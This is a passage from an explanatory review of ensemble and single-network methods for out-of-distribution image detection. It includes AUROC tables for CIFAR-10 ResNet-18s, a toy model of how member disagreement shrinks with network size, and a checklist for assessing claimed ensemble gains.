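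If a class has a probability of 0.6 and the permitted shifts range from −0.5 to 0.5, its plausible probability ranges from 0.48 to 0.71. The OOD score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy among the distributions in the set.

The table gives AUROCs as percentages for ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. The credal wrapper uses the range of predictions from ordinary, separately trained networks. The credal Bayesian ensemble uses networks that learn distributions over their weights. The evidential network outputs a single Dirichlet distribution. The feature-density method fits a normal distribution to the features of each class.

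| Method | Networks | House numbers | Places365 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decalibration, $\alpha = 1$ | 1 | 89.4 | 88.6 | 86.8 | 93.3 | 84.4 |
| Evidential network | 1 | 93.8 | 88.9 | 88.7 | 94.0 | 86.6 |
| Feature density | 1 | 97.3 | 96.9 | 87.3 | 89.2 | 96.9 |
| Credal Bayesian ensemble | 5 | 84.3 | 82.9 | 83.1 | 85.1 | 80.9 |
| Credal wrapper | 5 | 94.3 | 90.4 | 90.5 | 93.9 | 87.9 |
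| Credal wrapper | 10 | 95.7 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 95.2 | 89.0 |

Decalibration, which uses a single network, performs worse than the credal wrapper on every dataset but better than the five-member Bayesian ensemble, so a single network can outperform some ensembles. The main advantage of decalibration is that it needs no training beyond the original network. Hofman and colleagues were also able to apply it to CLIP, for which training an ensemble would be impractical.

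Performance depends heavily on $\alpha$. On house numbers, AUROC was 89.4% at $\alpha = 1$, 74.4% at 0.8 and only 30.3% at 0.4, which is far worse than chance. The method detected OOD pictures best when it allowed the smallest shifts from the original prediction.

The feature-density method beats ten networks on three of the five datasets while using the same single ResNet-18 as decalibration. But ImageNet contains many dogs and birds, which are CIFAR-10 classes, so the 96.9% AUROC on ImageNet probably depends partly on how the pictures look. On CIFAR-100, the usual near-OOD test, the ten-network wrapper leads every single-network method in the table by about three points or more. However, it requires ten times as much training, and the experiment doesn't include a larger single network for comparison.

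These 2026 detector comparisons all used one architecture at a time. The BatchEnsemble and credal experiments used ResNet-18, and MoDEX's comparison with five networks used VGG-16. They show what extra copies of the same architecture can add, but give no evidence about mixing architectures.

### Do larger networks disagree less?

If disagreement predicts the benefit of a larger network, ensemble members that are already large may disagree less. Averaged over random seeds, a network's Brier score is a fixed part plus the variance of its predictions between seeds. As a simple example, suppose that variance is 0.08 for a small network, and that a large network behaves like the average of four independent small ones.

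| Predictor | Variance between seeds |
|---|---|
| One small network | 0.08 |
| Four small networks | 0.02 |
| One large network | 0.02 |
| Four large networks | 0.005 |

The large network matches the four small ones, much as the WideResNet matched the four ResNet-18s. Ensembling lowers the Brier score by 0.06 for four small networks but by only 0.015 for four large ones. Real networks will not follow this model exactly, because widening a network can also change the fixed part of its error.

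Apart from the effect of size, sharing weights can also reduce disagreement between members. Gillis and colleagues describe how heads on one shared network can converge on the same function, especially during long training, and Kirsch also discusses this failure. On a small convolutional network, Gillis and colleagues added a training term that encourages uncorrelated activations, which reduced the calibration error from 0.135 to 0.090. A deep ensemble of ten networks reached 0.035 but used ten times the compute.

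The experiments with these heads and with BatchEnsemble show that sharing weights can remove disagreement, but both used small image networks. To show that size itself has this effect, researchers would have to train separate networks of increasing size on the same data and measure their disagreement on ID and OOD pictures.

Less disagreement would not necessarily make detection worse. In the tests by Turkoglu and colleagues, the ensemble whose members disagreed far less detected OOD pictures about equally well, and scores such as average energy do not depend on disagreement at all. But averaging would help less, so there would be less reason to use several large networks.

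### Checking a claimed ensemble gain

A reader can test a claimed gain with these questions:

- **Which rival did the ensemble beat?** A win over the average member is weak evidence. Look for the best member, chosen on validation data, and for a single model with the same accuracy or budget.
- **Did both sides use the same score?** A single network's energy had a lower average FPR95 than the entropy of five networks in Xia and Bouganis's test, so a new score can pass for a benefit of ensembling.
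- **Does the cost include everything?** Count the candidates that the designer trained and discarded, as well as memory, arithmetic and the delay on the actual hardware.
- **Were the test pictures from new classes?** Better accuracy on blurred or restyled pictures of known classes does not establish better OOD detection.
- **Does the gain hold on near-OOD data?** A large lead on house numbers can disappear on CIFAR-100, as MoDEX's did.
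- **What does the metric count as positive?** This changes FPR95 and AUPR. AUPR also depends on the mix of ID and OOD pictures.
- **How much do the results vary between seeds?** Ensembles that share members are not independent repetitions.
- **Which data did the researchers use to choose the settings?** A value such as $\alpha$ can decide the result, so they must choose it without the test datasets.
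- **If the claim concerns architecture, is there a same-architecture control?** It should use the best of the designs.
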